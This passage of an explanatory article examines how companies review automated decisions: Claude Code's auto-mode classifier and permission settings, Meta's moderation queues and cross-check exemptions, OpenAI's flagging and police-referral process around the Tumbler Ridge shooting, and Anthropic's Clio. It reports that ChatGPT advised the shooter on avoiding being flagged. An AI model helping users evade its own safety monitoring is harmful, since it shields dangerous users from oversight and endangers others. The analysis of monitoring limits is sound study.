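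The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. If people disagree as much, some apparent mistakes by tired reviewers may be differences of opinion.

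In Turan's table, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who has to check everything lets 39% of the danger through, while one with a capacity of 25 and the ideal threshold lets 42% through. Within the model, then, doubling the reviewer's capacity does slightly more good than choosing the best threshold. This matters for developers who run several agents at once, because all the sessions draw on the same person's attention. The Nuro engineer told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open in auto mode and checks in when he needs to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

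### Who chooses the settings

Anthropic makes the largest single decision about review in Claude Code, which is the mode a new session starts in. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. Anthropic based this change partly on population monitoring, which showed patterns across its users that no single developer could have noticed from her own prompts.

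Enterprise customers, and those who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface or a cloud provider, at first kept manual approval unless they opted in. Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change, and it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers too. In an update of 22 October, it said that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. Separately, sessions start in manual mode by default at organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

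Administrators can fix the starting mode for a whole organisation, turn auto mode off, or change what the classifier treats as trusted. According to Anthropic, the classifier by default treats only the working folder and the online copies of the project linked to it as trusted, so it blocks an upload to the company's own cloud storage until someone adds that storage to the settings. Another setting requires a human decision before the agent sends code to a shared repository or opens a pull request. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

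Users can also write their own exceptions, and before auto mode many had written very broad ones. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It put the share that allow any command at 5%, and the share with rules for a whole programming language, which allow nearly as much, at 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 13.6% in the tester experiment therefore looks too high as an estimate for everyday manual review, because the testers at least got a prompt. Auto mode keeps the narrow rules but suspends the broadest ones and sends the commands they cover to the classifier.

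Companies can also monitor their agents across sessions. Claude Code can export records of permission decisions and mode changes (Soldani, 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*). Gusto's developer-tools team found that auto mode had blocked at least one action in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure shows that the classifier blocks some actions, but a classifier that missed half of all dangerous actions could produce the same 10%. To rule that out, the team would have to read some of the sessions in which the classifier blocked nothing.

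## Social media moderation: how Meta ranks its review queue and whom it exempts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly has people examine a sample of what its software let through, as Gusto's team would have had to do. They could never examine all of it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users post hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, and Meta removed less than 1% of them for breaking its rules in the third quarter of 2025.

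### From upload to decision

Software checks each uploaded post against Meta's rules, the Community Standards. Posts that the software rates as almost certain to break a rule may be removed automatically, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). If a violation is less certain, the post joins a queue for human reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. All other posts stay up, and nobody at Meta looks at one unless a user reports it or it is included in a sample.

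A user report doesn't guarantee human review, because Meta lets software resolve some reports, either by acting on the post or by leaving it alone. Under an older system, reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, too many of which concerned minor or clearly harmless posts.

Two score thresholds determine how many posts human reviewers see. Posts that score above the lower threshold enter the review queue, and the software automatically removes those that score above the higher one. If Meta lowers the threshold for automatic removal, reviewers get fewer posts and the software wrongly removes more.

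Meta often publishes the share of violations it caught before users reported them. In 2025 it removed over 159 million scam ads, 92% before anyone reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The 92% is a share of the ads Meta found, so it doesn't account for the ads Meta missed.

### Ranking three posts

Meta names three main factors that decide which posts reviewers see first: severity (how likely the post is to lead to harm), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it breaks a rule. It doesn't give the weights, so the scores and weights below are imaginary. Post A is a veiled threat in a small group, post B is a gory video that is spreading fast, and post C is almost certainly spam. Each post gets a score from 0 to 10 for severity ($S$), spread ($V$) and likelihood ($L$), and reviewers start with the highest weighted sum:

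$$\text{priority} = w_S S + w_V V + w_L L$$

| | Severity | Spread | Likelihood | Priority if severity weighs most (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Priority if spread weighs most (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Priority if likelihood weighs most (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: veiled threat | 9 | 2 | 4 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| B: gory video | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| C: spam | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

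Each post ranks first under one of the weightings. If reviewers have time for only two posts, they read the threat only when severity has the most weight. A manager might still prefer to give likelihood the most weight, because precision improves when reviewers skip the hard case. If the likelihood scores are treated as chances out of ten, reviewers who open B and C can expect to find 1.4 violations, while those who open A and B can expect to find 0.9.

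Meta could also multiply the three scores, since harm times audience times probability roughly gives the expected harm. That puts B first with 180, then A with 72 and C with 54. Multiplying a factor by a weight wouldn't affect this order, because every post's score would change by the same proportion.

Meta says it prioritizes severe posts that could cause harm offline and posts that are spreading quickly. The order matters even if reviewers eventually reach everything, because a post gets most of its views while it is new. The order also affects what the software learns, since Meta trains it on reviewers' decisions. Meta argues that the software learns more from difficult cases than it did from a stream of harmless user reports. That seems right, but the software can't learn this way from posts that never reach a reviewer, so if it ranks a kind of violation low, it may continue to do so.

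### Sampling views

To estimate how much gets past the software and the reviewers, Meta uses a measure it calls prevalence. In the benefits example, prevalence was the share of claims that were wrong. Meta's version is a share of views:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{estimated views of violating content}}{\text{estimated views of all content}}$$

Meta samples views, which are instances of content appearing on someone's screen, and people label the post in each view as violating or not. It samples views rather than posts because a violating post might reach a million people or nobody. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts and 1,000,000 views in a day, and 100 of the posts break a rule. If each of those 100 gets 10 views, they account for 0.1% of views. If one of them gets 20,000 views instead, the share rises to about 2.1%. A sample of posts would give an estimate of about 1% in both cases.

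Prevalence also counts the views a post received before Meta removed it, so faster reviewing can lower prevalence even if reviewers catch no more violations than before. Meta argued in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) that it needed a measure covering both late removals and content that nobody had detected or reported.

In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). At that rate, someone who sees 500 posts a day would see about one that is violent or graphic. This is an average, so some people presumably see far more.

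Even allowing for rounding, a simple random sample would need nearly 800,000 labeled views to produce such a narrow range. For some types of violation, Meta reduces the uncertainty with a stratified sample that draws more heavily from places where violations are more likely. For the rarest types, it publishes only an upper limit. Its example is 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, which by the rule of three would require a sample of about 7,500 views with no violations.

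Labellers make mistakes, so two people may label the same sample, with a third to break ties. The measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private messages.

### Cross-check: more reviews for selected accounts

Prevalence doesn't count posts that Meta removes by mistake. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, has warned that relying on prevalence as the main measure of success may encourage the company to automate removals without enough protection against wrongful ones. When the Board studied the problem, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day.

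Meta's cross-check programme makes an exception to its normal review process for some users. Meta usually acts at once when software or a reviewer decides that a post breaks a rule, but a post from an account on a cross-check list stays up until more people have reviewed it. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* described the programme using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Her disclosures showed that it covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, and the Board replied in December 2022.

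Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from that reply, the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. Meta's lists covered governments and civic figures, people involved in major world events, media organisations and businesses (including advertisers and creators), and accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake, that posed a legal risk, or whose content was already under review. A business could qualify by spending or generating enough money on Meta's apps. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, and its highest sensitivity tag meant that a complaint might reach the chief executive.

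Meta had a team to ensure all eligible government officials were on the lists, but no systematic way of finding journalists or human rights defenders. The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 42% of the content that went through this review. The Board repeatedly asked to see the list itself, and after almost five months Meta gave it limited data without names.

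A listed account's post could receive up to five reviews. After the initial finding of a violation, the post went to a regional team and then to a central Early Response Team. Sometimes that team reviewed it again with legal, policy and communications staff, and occasionally it went to the company's leadership. If reviewers at any stage found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up, but no one before the Early Response Team could take it down.

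This design makes wrongful removals rare but wrongful clearances common. If each later reviewer independently misjudged one post in ten, two reviewers would both condemn a harmless post 1% of the time, but at least one would clear a violating post 19% of the time. With four reviewers, the chance of a wrongful clearance would be 34%. Meta told the Board that it preferred wrongful clearances to wrongful removals for cross-checked posts because of "the perception of censorship".

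Decisions took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one item waited 222 days. A few very long waits can pull up an average, so a typical post may have waited less, but a post gets most of its views within a few days. Users could see, like and share posts throughout the wait.

The best-known example is the footballer Neymar, who, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, posted intimate images of another person without consent. The *Guardian* reported that the video stayed up for more than a day and that an internal review had counted 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. But the post was severe, was spreading to a huge audience and clearly broke the rules, so any of the three weightings above would have put it near the front of a queue. The Board found it hard to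 see how any prioritisation system could have left it waiting. Meta removed the content but didn't disable the account, although it told the Board that this would have been the normal penalty.

### What happens when nobody reaches a post

In response to criticism, Meta added a second route in 2021, called general secondary review, which covers posts by any user. Software called the cross-check ranker selects from the posts Meta is about to act on, using factors such as the topic, the expected audience and the probability that the first decision was a mistake. Both routes rely on the same reviewers, who handle posts from listed accounts first.

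| | Listed accounts | Posts picked by the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before removal | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| If no reviewer reaches the post | It stays up | Meta enforces its first decision after two to four days |
| First decisions that reviewers overturned | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80% in February 2022, about 70% from March to May |

The second row probably matters most to users. A shortage of reviewers keeps a celebrity's post online and takes an ordinary person's post down.

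The ranker selects likely mistakes, so an overturn rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of all Meta's removals were wrong. But if the posts that ran out of time before review resembled the ones that reviewers reached, about seven in ten of them were harmless and Meta acted on them anyway. The true share may be somewhat lower, because reviewers presumably started with the posts that looked most like mistakes.

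Meta measured cross-check's success by its overturn rate, the share of initial decisions against posts that reviewers reversed, and wanted the rate to be high. But reviewers could reach 100% by clearing every post, so the rate doesn't measure whether their final decisions were correct. Meta gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it compared the accuracy of those decisions with that of decisions made outside cross-check.

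Meta also used what it called "technical corrections", which automatically blocked a particular penalty for a particular account. They mainly concerned spam and impersonation, and Meta applied about a thousand a day, partly to save reviewers' time. It admitted that in the past different teams had each granted exemptions to the same account, which left some accounts exempt from many penalties without anyone intending it. Reviewers working on the queue could hardly have noticed, because the corrections overrode the penalties before the posts reached cross-check.

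### The Board's advice and Meta's reply

Meta justifies cross-check by arguing that rules applied at enormous scale sometimes remove posts that should stay up. The examples it gave the Board included journalists' reports on armed groups, hateful posts shared to condemn them, and photographs of women after breast surgery. A wrongful removal also does more damage when millions of people rely on the account for news. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, told the Board that such a system was arguably necessary, although it wanted far more transparency.

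The Oversight Board agreed that a safeguard against mistakes could be useful, but concluded that Meta had built this one mainly around its business interests. It made 32 recommendations. Among other things, it wanted Meta to:

- separate accounts that matter for human rights from those that matter commercially, so that they stop competing for reviewers;
- remove or hide posts with apparently severe violations while they await further review;
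- clear the backlog without raising the ranker's threshold to make the queue shorter;
- publicly mark listed politicians, state bodies and business partners;
- publish how many views violating posts collected while cross-check kept them up.

Meta said it would implement 11 of the 32 recommendations fully and 15 in part, assess whether one was feasible, and take no further action on five. It agreed to clear the backlog and to separate the two kinds of account where possible. It refused to mark accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets and help people game the system. It also declined to publish how many views violating posts collected during review, which would have been the most direct measure of the harm. Meta replied that it already removed some of the most severe posts while review was pending. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that cross-checked posts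 stay fully accessible, unless the exception was small or new.

It is difficult to tell how much has changed since then, because "implementing fully" is a statement of intent and Meta's reply, last updated in October 2024, includes no new decision times or backlog figures to compare with those of 2022. Meta has published a description of both routes and the kinds of account that qualify, and it says it audits most listed accounts every year. In April 2024 it renamed the listed-account route Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. Meta also said it would explore a proposal that could make a real difference, which is to let listed accounts' posts revert to the earlier decision after a certain time when volumes surge, as everyone else's already do.

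### January 2025: waiting for reports

In January 2025 Meta narrowed its automated detection across all accounts to illegal content and the most severe violations, including terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it decided to wait for user reports. The company wanted to allow more speech and remove fewer harmless posts.

Relying on users to report posts works badly when nobody who sees a post objects to it, as when members of a private group share abuse about people outside the group.

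Meta presented the early results as a success, reporting in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by half while the prevalence of most types of violation was "largely unchanged". By the next quarter, the company claimed that mistakes had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis. Engadget, in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, accused Meta of spinning the figures as a victory when violent content, bullying and harassment had all increased on Facebook.

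Meta may have halved its mistakes by removing less content rather than by judging it better. Total removals fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If 10% of removals are wrong, cutting removals from 100 to 50 cuts mistakes from 10 to 5 with no gain in accuracy. The later 75% fall in mistakes is harder to explain this way, unless removals fell by as much.

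Comparing the share of removals that were correct before and after the change would settle this. Meta now estimates that share by relabelling a sample of the content it has acted on, but its first published global figures cover the third quarter of 2025, too late to provide a baseline. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes them as over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. Meta prefers to emphasise that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. That is consistent with about one removal in ten being a mistake, which matters more to a user whose post was removed.

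The reported prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024. Meta has given a different explanation almost every time the figure changed, so it is also hard to know what happened to actual prevalence.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes |
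| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first increase is evidence that the January change had a drawback, since Meta itself attributes part of the increase to the effort to avoid mistakes. The larger increase that followed is weaker evidence, because labellers who have learned to recognise more violations will find more of them even if users see the same posts. Better training had also raised the measured prevalence of violent content in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Having the newly trained labellers relabel old samples would show how much of an increase comes from the training.

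### 2026: fewer contractors, more AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to newer AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. Those contractors come from companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Under the plan, people would still write the rules, train and test the systems, and make the highest-risk decisions, such as ruling on appeals over disabled accounts and reporting users to the police.

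Part of Meta's argument is that software is better suited than people to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods. It also says that software can connect signals that look harmless on their own. In one test, the AI identified a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages.

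The company published several other test results. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A third, which looked for fraudulent shopping sites, reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

The result on solicitation is the most impressive because it covers both missed violations and mistakes, but Meta gave no sample size. It is hard to judge the figure of 5,000 scam attempts without knowing how many the system missed. The 7% figure looks modest next to the others, but it may be the best guide to what users will notice, because it measures what people saw after a broader test.

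These were early tests, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) commits the company to switching only where a system has consistently outperformed existing methods, and to monitoring it afterwards. Social Media Today, a trade publication, suspected that Meta, which is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, also wants to replace its own moderators to help show that the technology is worth the money.

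The first figures since the announcement are mildly encouraging. Meta says that by the end of June 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, with Instagram up from about 87% in the third quarter of 2025. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But the rollout will take years, so it is too early to tell from these figures how Meta's platforms will fare with far fewer contractors.

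The measure may also have changed between those two quarters. In March, Meta said it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The change makes sense because platforms need frequent measurements to spot new harms and test their responses, and human labelling is slow, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. But if similar models remove posts and label the samples, they may share blind spots. Posts with a coded phrase for drug sales that neither model detects would stay on the platform and count as harmless in the estimate. To guard against that, Meta would need people to keep labelling a random part of the sample without seeing the AI's answer.

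## Chatbot safety teams: flagged conversations and counts across all users

Chatbot companies depend almost entirely on software to find the conversations that a person should read. Anyone who sees a Facebook post can report it, but a chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant, who is unlikely to report herself. Companies also have a privacy reason to limit human review, even if they could afford more of it, because people tell chatbots things they would never post, and most of the conversations that a reviewer opens by mistake belong to harmless users.

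### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described how the company handles ChatGPT users who seem to be planning to harm others. When its systems detect such a user, OpenAI sends the conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban the account. If reviewers decide that a case involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer it to the police.

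A later post, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), sets out the steps in more detail:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools, and flags possible violations.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer may dismiss it, find a violation or pass it on for closer review.
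3. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes the account and may ban the same user's other accounts. The user can appeal.
4. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a longer investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the level of risk.
5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

A conversation is referred to the police only if the software flags it for a human reviewer and it then meets OpenAI's rule for referrals. The threshold for banning a user is lower than the threshold for a referral, so OpenAI can ban someone it considers dangerous without reporting them.

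OpenAI treats self-harm differently. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Instead, it trains ChatGPT to respond with empathy and direct the person to a crisis line. If the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parents, without showing them the conversation. In April 2026 it was planning a feature to let adults name a trusted contact who would receive similar alerts.

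### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eleven days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had closed an account of hers in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, as Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) recounts.

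In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that automated software had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees had debated whether to contact the police, according to the *Journal*'s sources as summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

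The case involves at least three separate questions: whether the flag worked, whether the reviewers applied the threshold, and whether the threshold was right.

On the first account, the flag worked, because OpenAI's software picked out one user among hundreds of millions and people read her conversations eight months before the attack.

OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but O'Leary says the company discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. Mother Jones, which reviewed material from her chat history, reports that she kept discussing firearms and violence with ChatGPT until February 2026. Either the software didn't flag those conversations, or it flagged them and nobody connected them with the earlier ban. An earlier Mother Jones report found that the chatbot had advised her on how to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews'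 *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

A ban also makes a person harder for reviewers to follow. It ends the conversations on the account they know about, and if the person returns under another name, a new reviewer may see what looks like a new user with no history. When OpenAI bans someone for violence without telling the police, much depends on how well it detects returning users.

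### Did the reviewers apply the threshold?

The evidence on the second question is disputed. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). They also allege that company leaders vetoed the recommendation and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). His denial does not address what the safety team recommended.

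Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI says its threshold requires a risk to be credible and imminent, and a reviewer might reasonably find a threat credible but not imminent. The attack came eight months after the review, which is longer than "imminent" ordinarily means. If the plaintiffs' account of the two employees is accurate, the company may have overruled good judgment or correctly applied a bad rule. The internal messages from June 2025 would help show which happened.

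### Was the threshold right?

OpenAI has more or less conceded that its earlier referral criteria were too rigid. O'Leary wrote that the company had made them more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

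OpenAI's new criteria no longer require a named target, which is in tension with the company's defence in court. In November its lawyers pointed out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That is still relevant to what OpenAI could have foreseen.

O'Leary's letter says that work on the new criteria had begun "several months" before late February 2026, so at least some of them were probably in force before the attack. When an organisation lowers a threshold, some past cases that fell just short of the old one will meet the new one. If OpenAI had rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have referred this one in time, but the letter doesn't mention any such review.

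A referral might also have helped because the police knew things that OpenAI didn't. Officers had previously held Van Rootselaar under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and the lawsuits allege that the authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. A local officer might have considered the violent conversations alongside that history, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has to guess whether the user has a weapon. But the police had already intervened at least once and the attack still happened, so nobody can say that a call in June would have prevented it.

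### What a lower threshold would cost

One terrible case can show that a threshold missed something, but it can't show where the threshold should be. That depends on how many harmless people a lower one would catch. Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. The software flags 64 of them, along with one in every 10,000 other users, or 80,000 people. Reviewers then apply either a strict referral rule or a looser one. (All these numbers are imaginary.)

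| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real planners referred, out of 64 flagged | 32 | 48 |
| Harmless users referred, out of 80,000 flagged | 400 | 4,000 |
| Share of referrals that are real | 7.4% | 1.2% |

Under the looser rule, the police receive reports on 16 more real planners and 3,600 more harmless people, or 225 harmless people for each extra planner. Neither rule catches the 16 planners whom the software never flagged.

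Whether the chance to stop a school shooting justifies 225 unnecessary checks depends largely on what happens after a referral. The checks seem well worth making if an officer searches a database and makes a phone call. If armed officers turn up at the door, some of those visits will end badly. The police also have limited time, and a force that receives mostly false alarms may stop taking the company's referrals seriously.

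Many users objected even to the stricter policy of August 2025. Al-Sibai covered the backlash for the technology site Futurism in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, which Slashdot quoted at length. Al-Sibai raised the danger of sending armed police to someone in a mental health crisis, and asked how OpenAI would locate users and deal with "swatters", who might pose as someone else and type threats to get the police to raid that person's home.

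Another argument for restraint is that people who fear a police visit may stop confiding in the chatbot. Some of them would lose a source of help, and reviewers would miss warning signs. The size of this effect is hard to guess, since Van Rootselaar continued discussing violence after OpenAI had banned her once.

Better data would improve both sides' arguments. OpenAI could reread a random sample of the violent accounts it has banned without a referral, just as the benefits agency samples its unflagged claims. It could also publish how many people it refers to the police and how many of those referrals the police considered worth following up. It already publishes a count of its child safety reports, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. O'Leary has promised to work on transparency about reports to the police.

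### What Canada asked for, and the lawsuits

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the attack and asked for a direct point of contact between the company and Canadian police. OpenAI agreed, and also promised to get better at detecting returning users, direct people in distress to local services, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

By late April, Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's safety protocols, and the minister, Evan Solomon, said that "all options are on the table", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In November, the province's departing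 attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged her successors to keep pressing the federal government to change the Criminal Code.

Seven families and victims sued OpenAI in California in April, partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering. Another 30 plaintiffs, including students and teachers from the school, sued on 2 September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Later that month, British Columbia sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

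OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects chatbot conversations. Under California law, psychotherapists can have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens, and one plaintiff wants the court to apply that duty here. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a company that has read and assessed a threat should have a similar duty.

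On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the conversations sealed. She allowed OpenAI to hide only one name and passages with practical instructions for making weapons, and set 8 December as the date for filing the rest publicly, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia on 17 December. Whether the company had a duty to warn was still undecided.

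### Counting people in distress

Suicide risk is far too common among ChatGPT's users for the kind of review that threats to others receive. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society puts the two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. (The two figures can't simply be added together, because some people show both kinds of sign.)

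If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million, the work would take 100,000 hours a week. At 30 hours of reviewing per person, that is about 3,300 full-time reviewers, assuming the software flags exactly the right people. If it instead caught 80% of the people at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 9 million users a week, only about one in nine of them correctly, and OpenAI would need roughly 25,000 reviewers. Helping the people they found would take much longer than five minutes each.

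OpenAI calls its estimates an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially, because small differences in how it measures such rare conversations have a large effect on the result. For example, suppose an analyst uses software to flag 1.2 million of 800 million users, has people check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged, and adds the two estimates together. If the reviewers find that 80% of the flagged users are at risk, that group contributes 960,000 to the total. The total is then 1.04 million if one in 10,000 of the unflagged users is also at risk, and 1.76 million if one in 1,000 is.

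As with the benefits claims, the unflagged group takes more work to check. By the rule of three, an analyst would have to read the conversations of 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged users, and find no one at risk, to be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged users are at risk. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would mean reading the conversations of 30,000 users, nearly all of whom have said nothing relevant and might resent the intrusion.

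The figures also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05% of messages, a third of the share for users. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the user figure covers only explicit signs. The unit matters too, since a person who writes one such message among a hundred ordinary ones counts fully in the weekly share of users but adds very little to the share of messages. Meta's measure also depends on its unit, since it counts views rather than posts.

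These counts are mainly useful for changing the chatbot. OpenAI reported alongside them that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use. In a separate test on 630 difficult conversations, mental health experts found 52% fewer undesired answers than from an older model, GPT-4o. The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But a change like this reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who would never be flagged, and 3,300 reviewers could not reach them all.

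Some warning signs only become clear over several conversations. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries", which record earlier signs so that the chatbot can take them into account later. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes about the user.

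### Clio: finding patterns without reading the conversations

OpenAI's estimates start from a list of problems that it already knew it wanted to measure. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to look for problems that nobody had thought to list. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details.
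2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
3. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
4. Clio drops clusters that come from too few conversations or too few accounts. An outside analysis, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which disputes that Clio's safeguards protect privacy, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
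5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters into broader and narrower categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

An analyst might see a cluster about job applications and its size without opening any conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about 49 dollars. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category. Real conversations are probably messier, so its accuracy in practice may be lower.

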